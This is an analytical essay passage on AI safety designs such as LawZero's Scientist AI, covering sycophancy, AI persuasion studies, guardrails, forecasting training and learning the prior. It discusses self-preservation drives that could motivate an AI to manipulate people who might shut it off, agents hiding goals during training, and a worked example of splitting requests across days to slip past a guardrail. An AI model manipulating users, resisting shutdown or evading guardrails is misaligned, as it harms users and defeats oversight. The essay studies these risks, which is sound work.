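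Asking for explanations may not reveal hidden authors either. The theory with hidden authors and the ordinary theory make the same predictions about every record so far, so training doesn't penalize an Explainer for mentioning only ordinary causes. The paper also requires future events to follow mechanisms already at work in the past. That excludes a theory in which the laws of nature change tomorrow, but it doesn't seem to exclude one in which the same patient author has been at work all along.

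Bengio and colleagues treat a malicious process in the network's weights as a separate problem. Such a process would make the Predictor's answers differ from the posterior, which training penalises. Training does not protect against a posterior that itself favours the hidden authors. In that case, the safety argument also requires that a system giving exactly the posterior's answers would be safe to use behind the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues say that developers must check or assume this for each kind of harm and each way of using the system.

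## Whether a system that models speakers will manipulate its readers

A system that can discount a seller's praise of a well must have learned what sellers say, who they say it to, and which buyers believe them. Anyone who wanted to sell the water could use the same knowledge. So the system could mislead the people who read its answers, as well as be misled by writers.

A system can know how people persuade each other without trying to persuade its readers. Bengio and colleagues distinguish between predicting what agents do, including their lies, and choosing predictions for their effect on the world. Knowledge of persuasion could still lead to manipulation in three ways. The system could copy the style of manipulative writers. Its developers could train it on human approval, which rewards whatever pleases people. Or someone could ask it which words would persuade a particular person, and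 get a good answer.

### Copying manipulative writers

A next-token imitator trained on thousands of investment brochures will continue a new brochure with more sales talk. Bengio argues in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) that people wrote the training text to pursue their own goals, and that an imitator reproduces those goals along with the patterns in the text. Bengio is less concerned about sales talk than about drives such as self-preservation, a pervasive theme in human writing. Reinforcement learning may produce this drive even without imitation, because staying in operation helps with almost any goal, and Bengio thinks imitation may strengthen it. An AI with such a drive could have a motive to manipulate the people who might switch it off.

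Cohen and Hutter (2025) take a much calmer view in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they had. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and good training makes poor imitations unlikely.

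Cohen and Hutter also rebut six arguments to the contrary. One, from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that an imitator that can simulate people who plan must contain something that can plan, and a good planner would discover that controlling people helps it achieve its goals. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planning routine needs a goal, a set of possible actions and a model of their effects. To imitate a manager who plans to manufacture computers by sending emails, the imitator runs the routine with the manager's goal and possible actions. This produces a plan for the manager, which has no effect on computer production until somebody sends the emails.

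This reply works for factories but less well for persuasion. If the imitator simulates a salesman and writes down his next words, a client who reads them receives the pitch. The reply is stronger for the Scientist AI's Predictor, which can simulate a salesman to estimate a probability and show the reader only that probability.

Another of the six arguments is that a network might come to contain an agent that imitates people well during training in order to pursue its own goals later. Cohen and Hutter answer that during training such an agent could only keep approving the imitation. A constant "yes" would do that just as well, so training should gradually remove the agent. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive. LawZero's protection against hidden goals relies instead on training that ignores the consequences of the system's answers.

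The weakest step in the simple argument is the claim about what people would do with total control, since nobody has ever had it. The conclusion is also limited to extinction. Many people flatter, mislead and defraud each other, so an imitator can do the same and still be accurate. Cohen and Hutter can therefore be right about extinction while Bengio is right that imitation passes on some bad human habits.

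The two camps also overlap. Cohen co-wrote LawZero's 2026 paper and an earlier one with Hutter, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. When developers train a predictive model further by reinforcement learning, they commonly penalise it for diverging too far from the original model. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025), Cohen, Hutter and colleagues showed that this safeguard can fail when the original model is a Bayesian predictor. Cohen and Hutter consider long-term planning agents far more dangerous than imitators, whereas Bengio worries about both.

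Contextualization should prevent most of the copying, because the dataset records a brochure only as something a company published. When somebody asks about the investment, the Predictor returns a number, which can't reproduce the brochure's tone. Poisoned text could still make the number wrong, but in that case the text's writer has misled both the system and its readers.

### Rewarding answers that please

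The second way to make a system manipulative is to train it on people's approval. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done or was thinking of doing 49% more often, on average, than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

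They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one of them, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that either affirmed what they had done or didn't. Those who talked to the affirming model rated themselves about 25% more "in the right", and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet participants in the three experiments rated affirming answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. They were also about 13% more likely to say they would ask an affirming model for advice again, and often described the affirming models as objective or honest.

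A developer who trains a model on ratings like these will reward flattery without meaning to. Cheng and colleagues didn't compare models before and after such training, so their study can't show how much of the 49% the training caused. A model that only imitates people should flatter about as often as they do, although strangers on a forum may be harsher than friends.

Developers of either design can leave out approval training, as LawZero plans to. The developer of an imitator would lose more by doing so, because the training that follows imitation also makes models usable as assistants and seems to have improved their scores on TruthfulQA.

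#### Explanations that readers find convincing

Readers' approval could still influence the Scientist AI through its explanations, since the system can show readers the statements that the Explainer proposed. Suppose that 90 of every 100 explanations are sound and 10 are slick but faulty. A sound explanation convinces half of readers, and a slick one convinces 80%. If the developers keep only the explanations that convinced a reader, they keep 45 sound ones and 8 slick ones, so the slick share rises from 10% to 15%. If they retrain the Explainer on those and repeat the process, the slick share reaches about 54% after five rounds, even though nobody has tried to deceive anyone.

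Bengio and colleagues instead want to judge explanations by their consistency, with training that penalises any explanation whose statements don't support its conclusion. Their rules also forbid choosing between trained Predictors by the effects of their answers, which surely include convincing a reader. But a company could break this rule almost by accident, by releasing whichever version its customers preferred in a trial.

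Consistency isn't enough to prevent manipulation either. Several explanations may be accurate and consistent but mention different facts, and a program that always shows the most reassuring one will mislead people, much as the seller did by publishing only the four clean tests.

### One investment, two questions

Suppose a retired teacher is considering putting her savings into a property fund. She asks, "Is this investment sound?", which we can take to mean that she will get at least her money back within five years. Most writing about the fund comes from people who sell it, so a pure imitator answers "yes" with a probability of 0.7 (the numbers here are invented). An assistant trained on approval may lean towards whatever answer she seems to hope for. The Predictor models sellers as likely to praise the fund whether or not it is sound, so it gives more weight to the accounts and puts the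 probability that the fund is sound at 0.2.

Suppose the fund's salesman asks, "What would a skilled salesman say to this client?" The imitator writes a pitch. The Predictor can also produce one by assigning probabilities to the salesman's next words. A good pitch is the correct answer because the question is about what a skilled salesman would say. Contextualization and the absence of approval training make no difference here.

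A program built around the Predictor can leave out the imaginary salesman. It writes many messages and uses the Predictor to estimate how likely the client is to invest after reading each one.

| Message to the client | Probability that she invests | Probability that the investment is sound |
|---|---|---|
| A fair summary of the accounts | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| "We have paid every investor on time for six years." | 0.30 | 0.2 |
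| "The offer closes on Friday." | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| "Two of your former colleagues have already joined." | 0.45 | 0.2 |

The program sends the last message. It has used the Predictor to manipulate the client, even though the Predictor has neither lied nor pursued a goal and every number in the table could be the correct posterior. A better speaker model would make the middle column more accurate and the manipulation more effective.

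An imitator could judge messages the same way. If it only writes what a salesman would say, its pitches should stay fairly close to what salesmen have already thought of, but a search through thousands of messages may find one that works better.

Bengio expects people to turn the Predictor into an agent, and wants to do it safely. He told 80,000 Hours that this can be done by asking the Predictor how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. He also warned that a clever search may find actions whose safety estimates are wrong. If all the thousands of candidate messages would harm the client, the search will tend to pick ones whose harm the Predictor underestimates.

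A plain answer to the first question can also change what people do. Suppose the fund's survival depends on whether its investors stay, and they all read the Predictor's estimate. If the published probability of survival is 0.9, they stay, and the fund has a 90% chance of surviving. If it is 0.1, they withdraw their money, and the chance is 10%. Either estimate is accurate once published. Here, Bengio and colleagues let the surrounding program choose between the accurate answers, using explicit rules that people can audit. This seems sensible, but those rules would then determine what happens to the investors.

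### How well AI persuades people

Experiments with current language models suggest how persuasive the salesman's answer could be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In most of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. The debaters included four world champions, had chosen the issues themselves, and had prepared for about eight hours.

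In the last experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, while professional fundraisers raised it by less than 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the effect of AI on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect an effect of the human persuaders.

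The AI wrote 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. This makes Cohen and Hutter's argument less reassuring, because a system could write much as a person does and still have more influence than any person by writing much more. The models tested weren't pure imitators, though, so the result applies only by analogy.

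Conversations with more checkable claims changed people's views more. The total number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of accurate ones. People were largely unable to tell which claims were accurate, and the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had made things up. If developers selected explanations for being convincing, they would probably get explanations full of claims, true or not.

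Chatbots seem to persuade people much less when they slip arguments into ordinary use than when they argue openly. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use as they liked and paid them to use it regularly. In one group, the chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the topic fitted naturally into a conversation. After eight weeks, the group's views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

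One reason is that 40% of the people in the first group never received the message. Even among those who did, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing remark is much weaker than a long argument. The group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues tested one issue with a deliberately restrained instruction, so a determined company might produce a larger effect.

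In both studies, the researchers told the models to persuade. The results are therefore good evidence of what somebody can get a model to do by asking, but little evidence of whether a model would manipulate people unprompted. They suggest that long conversations set up to persuade are a greater concern than a hidden slant in everyday answers. The Predictor's numbers leave little room for a slant, but a program that uses those numbers to write long messages would have plenty of room for one.

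### What the guardrail can withhold

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover deliberate misuse of an honest Predictor, hostile queries, or the safety of agents built on top of it. LawZero writes in its summary that the training produces "neither sycophant nor schemer", but not a saint. The Predictor can estimate whether an action would violate a moral principle without caring about the principle.

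LawZero protects against such requests with a guardrail that can withhold an answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%. The guardrail then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system returns "noprediction" instead.

The salesman's request is harder, because the guardrail compares the risk of answering with the risk of not answering. Harm here means that the client invests and loses money, which happens to 80% of those who invest. A clumsy salesman would persuade her 10% of the time without help and 45% with the best message, so the message raises the probability of harm from 8% to 36% and the odds about 6.5-fold. A guardrail that blocks any answer that more than doubles the odds of harm would withhold it. But an experienced salesman might have persuaded her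 40% of the time anyway. In that case the message raises the probability of harm only from 32% to 36% and the odds by a factor of 1.2, so the guardrail allows it.

Even that requires the designers to have listed a client's losses as a harm. The safety theorem concerns disasters that need many coordinated errors or very large errors, but a swindle may need only one convincing message and no error by the Predictor.

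A salesman could also split the request over several days. He could ask on Monday what retired teachers worry about and on Tuesday whose advice they trust, and neither answer would look harmful by itself. The Predictor keeps no memory between queries, which Bengio and colleagues count as a safety feature because it makes long-running schemes harder. To notice the pattern, the surrounding program would have to record what each user asks and give that record to the guardrail with each new question.

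## Designs that learn from little or no human text

The salesman can misuse the Predictor because it has learned so much about people. A system trained without human writing couldn't predict which message would persuade the retired teacher, and it couldn't pick up the villagers' mistakes. Several proposals seek these benefits by keeping human text out of training or relying on it less.

### Keeping people out of the data

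Kumar and Garrabrant, in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), urged researchers to put more work into AI systems that don't model people, mainly because such systems are easier to check. In their example, an AI is to design a transit system for a new city, and people first test the AI on invented cities and review its designs. If the AI has no model of its reviewers, a design that looks good to them probably does so because it is good.

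Suppose half of the designs are good, and reviewers pass 90% of the good ones and 20% of the flawed ones. A design that passes is then good with probability 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or 0.82. If the AI has learned what reviewers overlook, so that 80% of its flawed designs pass, the probability falls to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.40), or 0.53, barely above the 0.50 before review. Kumar and Garrabrant expect the pressure toward undetected flaws to be weaker without human models, but they accept that some remains. Developers who keep rejecting and repairing a system will tend to end up with one whose flaws they overlook.

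Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about bugs. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of a puzzle-solver's objective, the system fails to solve puzzles, but the same mistake in a system built to satisfy people's wishes could make it work against those people. They also write that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a system that can predict how people will react needs little modification to exploit them.

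Under a 2020 proposal called *STEM AI*, developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internals to make sure that it wasn't modeling anything else.

Garrabrant defended the general idea in a conversation with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021). He argued that researchers might learn to tell whether a network is thinking about physics or about people, but he saw almost no hope of telling honest thoughts about people from manipulative ones.

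Shah replied that how much a system learns about people depends mostly on its task, whoever supplies the feedback. Physics requires little knowledge of people, while marketing requires a great deal. But he came to agree with Garrabrant that a system learns about its supervisors if they supervise how it reasons and don't just grade its results. A developer who wants to keep a system from modeling people therefore has to give up much of that supervision, which Shah considered one of the better ways to make AI safe. He also thought the protection would not last. A system far more intelligent than people, if it had goals, might seek more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about people quickly.

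Neither Garrabrant nor Shah thought the plan likely to work, though Garrabrant thought its chances were high enough to deserve a lot of attention. Shah was slightly more pessimistic, and doubted that an AI could learn to reason well about science in general without learning it from people. The evidence so far supports his doubt. There are narrow successes, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, and AlphaGo Zero, which mastered Go by playing against itself. But the systems that now solve important open problems in mathematics are large language models, as de Neufville (2026) notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines*.

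A STEM AI could predict how a protein folds or determine from a chemical analysis whether a water sample contains arsenic, but it couldn't determine who forged a parchment, why a minister resigned or whether passengers would like the new trams. It couldn't serve as LawZero's guardrail either, because whether a chatbot's reply does harm, and how much, depends on how somebody takes it. Nor could it help make other AI systems do what people want, so it might speed up dangerous technology without helping anyone control it.

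Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever set them. An archive of measurements does too, because somebody decided what to measure and which results to keep, as the seller did with the four clean tests.

### Questions that events settle

Another approach lets the system read what people write but grades it on what happens. The developer takes questions with a deadline, such as whether a bill will pass by June, and has the system give each a probability p. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The *Brier score* is the squared error (p − y)², so lower is better. If the event has probability q, the expected score is

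q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p equals q. Nothing in this formula depends on what people say about the event. Suppose a fifth of property funds like the teacher's return their investors' money. A system that answers 0.7, because most writing about such funds is favourable, scores 0.41 on average. One that answers 0.2 scores 0.16.

Scoring forecasts against events penalizes a human simulator wherever people's expectations are wrong, which is an advantage over training on people's answers. The exception is when the referees who rule on whether an event happened make predictable mistakes, because the best strategy is then to forecast their ruling.

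*Future-as-Label* (2026) describes a typical training procedure. A language model writes four chains of reasoning about an event, each ending in a probability. Once the outcome is known, training makes the model more likely to write the chains that scored above the group's average. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), the model also received news articles from before the forecast date. The best version, which combined seven trained models, reached a Brier score of 0.190 and did significantly better than much larger models without this training.

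Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, let the model search for its own evidence. They trained it on 2,113 settled questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and filtered out web pages published after each question's cutoff date. Training reduced the average gap between the model's stated confidence and the actual frequencies from 0.185 to 0.128. On 265 new questions its Brier score was 0.254, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256, but answering 0.5 to every question would have beaten both with 0.25. The questions were hard, since Afifi and colleagues excluded those that bettors considered nearly settled, yet the bettors scored 0.189.

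When the models could see the betting price, their scores moved close to the bettors'. Hiding the price worsened their scores by 0.04 to 0.075, several times the effect of any training that Afifi and colleagues measured. The most useful evidence in this test was therefore the price, which summarizes what other people believed. Afifi and colleagues also cite a similar result from another group, whose model gained 7 points from training when it had research material to read and 3 points when it didn't.

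The best AI forecasters do much better than this. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in a summer 2026 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a gap statistically indistinguishable from a tie. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute also found probable parity with skilled humans on its own benchmark in July. These bots still depend on human text, though. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) explains that they are usually language models such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that guides them through a long research process.

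Training on events changes what the system is rewarded for, but modeling people still helps it earn that reward. Of Afifi and colleagues' training questions, 40% were about politics and 34% about cryptocurrency and finance. A system that forecasts those well has learned a lot about how people behave, and could probably rank the salesman's messages too.

Using live questions also carries a risk. If the system publishes its forecasts before the outcomes are known, and training later rewards accurate forecasts, it also rewards forecasts that make themselves come true, like the one that keeps the fund's investors from leaving. Past questions avoid this because the system's answers can't change the outcomes. Bengio and colleagues forbid rewarding the system on live questions in this way. They would let a later system train on outcomes observed after release, but only as ordinary records.

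The method works for any question that a dated event will decide, including some about history. For example, a developer can ask whether carbon dating will put a parchment after 1600. But no event will settle what a dying king said or why the minister resigned. Votes and purchases show what people choose, which isn't always what they want, as the client may discover after copying two former colleagues' investment. A forecaster can still answer questions about past words, motives and wants, but nobody can grade the answers. Users would have to hope that good habits learned on gradable questions carry over to these, as they would with anchors.

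### Hypotheses that people judge and data score

In Paul Christiano's proposal, *learning the prior*, people instead judge explanations, and the data are used to choose between them. Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* explains a simplified version using photographs of dogs.

Suppose a network learns to recognise dog breeds from labelled photos in which every husky stands on snow. It may learn that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or that a husky is any picture with a lot of white in the bottom half. Both rules fit the photos perfectly, but the second fails on photos of huskies on grass.

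People would never take the second rule seriously, and the method makes use of this. It searches for a written text z, a set of instructions for labelling photos, that maximises

log prior(z) + Σ log P(label | photo, z)

People supply both terms by judging how plausible the instructions are and how likely each label is for a photo if the instructions are right. If they find the wolf rule a thousand times more plausible than the snow rule, and the two fit the photos equally well, the wolf rule comes out a thousand times more probable. Because the search needs far more judgements than people have time for, networks learn to imitate them. People then use the most probable instructions the search finds to label new photos, and a network learns to imitate those labels.

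Barnes shows that this amounts to Bayesian updating with a human prior and human likelihoods. So the method still imitates people, but only their answers to questions such as "How likely is this label, if these instructions are right?" A network trained on the villagers' conversations learns to answer that the well is safe, whereas this method would train a network to predict how probable people find those conversations, assuming that arsenic has no taste and nobody has tested for it. The speaker model would be a text that anybody could read and criticise.

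People can also misjudge both the prior and the likelihoods. In 1975, doctors might have found the stress theory of ulcers a hundred times more plausible than a bacterial theory. If the bacterial theory made each patient's results 1.1 times as probable on average as the stress theory did, results from 100 patients would multiply its odds by about 14,000, putting it ahead by about 140 to one. Data can therefore correct a bad prior, but bad likelihoods are harder to correct because people also judge how well each theory fits the data. Doctors who wrongly thought the stress theory predicted the results equally well would have seen no reason to change their minds.

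The practical difficulties are severe, and Barnes calls the idea a research proposal rather than an algorithm. Searching through long texts is slow, and some knowledge may be impossible to put into words. Few people could write down everything they use to recognise a husky, let alone how proteins fold. The later *notes on learning the prior* also treat the form of these hypotheses as the central issue.

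Alternatively, z could be a neural network with written notes on what its parts do. But a note could describe the part that detects snow as a husky detector, and the network would fit the training photos just as well. The truth variable has the same problem, since a system could use the name "X is true" for the consensus. Barnes hopes that people would notice something wrong, such as a "husky detector" that ignores ears and fur. This might work for dogs, but a "truth detector" that responds to informed opinion seems harder to detect, because informed opinion depends on most of the things a real truth detector would.

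Unlike a STEM AI, this method could address history, motives and what people want, because people can judge hypotheses about them. But it cannot use explanations that nobody can follow, even with help, and it loses the independence from human judgement that made the other designs attractive.

### The question itself is in human words

A system that had learned only from instruments would still have to answer questions that people asked in ordinary language. To answer, it would have to work out which part of its model of the world the words refer to, and that depends on what the asker means. The system therefore seems to need a model of people after all, to interpret the questions rather than the evidence. Kumar and Garrabrant raise this difficulty too, writing that it is hard to see how a machine could turn a vague task into a correct specification without modelling humans.

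In an invented example, a system is asked "Did the treatment help the patient?" about an elderly woman with cancer. The system knows every measurement anybody could have made, and even exactly what would have happened without the treatment.

| What "help" might mean | With treatment | Without treatment | Did it help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tumour shrank | 40% smaller | 25% larger | Yes |
| She lived longer | 14 months | 11 months | Yes |
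| She had more days at home | 250 | 310 | No |
| She was alive for her granddaughter's wedding in month 12 | Yes | No | Yes |

No further fact about her body would settle the matter. A researcher comparing drugs probably wants to know about the tumour or her survival. Her husband, wondering whether he was right to urge her on, may be thinking of the days at home.

If the system gives the third reading a weight of 0.3 and the other readings a combined weight of 0.7, it will answer 0.7. That meets the requirement that an ambiguous question should get an uncertain answer, but it is a poor reply. The husband would think the doctors aren't sure what the treatment did, when they are completely sure and the uncertainty is about what his question meant.

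Bengio and colleagues allow only statements with a definite truth value, and suggest adding context to those without one. "Red is the best color" becomes a statement that a particular person prefers red. Similarly, "the treatment helped" could become "the treatment lengthened her life". This is sensible, but someone or something has to choose the context, and choosing well requires inferring what the husband wanted to know.

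#### Meaning and assertion

This argument shows that the system needs a model of what words mean. A speaker model must also predict when people will say them. "Safe" means the same thing in all the villages, but the villages differ in how often people call an unsafe well safe, whether from habit, ignorance or an interest in selling water. The system needs the word's meaning to understand the visitor's question, but it needs to model the villagers' habits only if it relies on their testimony.

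When 62 of 100 villagers called the well safe, their answers were evidence about a hidden fact, and the visitor had to work out how they came to give them. Suppose instead that 100 people read the patient's complete record, and 62 say that the treatment helped. They all have the same facts and no reason to mislead anyone. They disagree about what counts as help, so there is no hidden fact about her body for a better system to discover. It would be reasonable here to report what informed people would say, although doing so is what makes a human simulator dangerous when the facts are hidden.

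Without modelling assertions, a system can learn more of the meaning of some words than of others. Designers can specify "contains more than 10 micrograms of arsenic per litre" with a laboratory procedure. "Safe to drink" needs a list of substances and a view about how much risk is acceptable. Designers could choose these too, but if the visitor had different risks in mind, the system would answer the designers' question instead of the visitor's.

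Labelled examples can teach a system more than definitions can. They require only the weak assumption that the labellers can see what is in front of them and are trying to use the word properly. That isn't quite enough, because in the husky example the labels also fitted a rule about snow. The system also needs some idea of which categories people find natural, which is knowledge about human minds, though it would be of little use for persuading anyone.

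Learning meanings from ordinary text is much harder to separate from modelling assertions, because the system, like Davidson's and Lewis's interpreter, has to work out what words mean and what speakers believe at the same time. A system that learned "safe" only from what people in the hostile village say about their wells would conclude that the word means "unsafe".

Whether a treatment helped a patient depends partly on what she wanted, so even a system that understands the word "help" perfectly still needs evidence of her wishes, and that evidence is mostly what she said. She may have told her doctor that she wanted to fight on, and told a friend that she was only doing it for her husband. To decide which statement to believe, the system needs a model of how she chose her words for each listener. It therefore has to model speakers to interpret the evidence on questions like this one, however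 it learned its vocabulary.

For physical questions, a developer could use separate systems to interpret the question and to answer it. A language model would turn the question into a few precise statements, the asker would pick one, and a system trained only on measurements would assess it. The language model might still steer people, for example by offering the husband only the interpretations on which the treatment helped. But he could check the statements much more easily than the answer, since he would see them before choosing and could notice that none of them mentioned her days at home.
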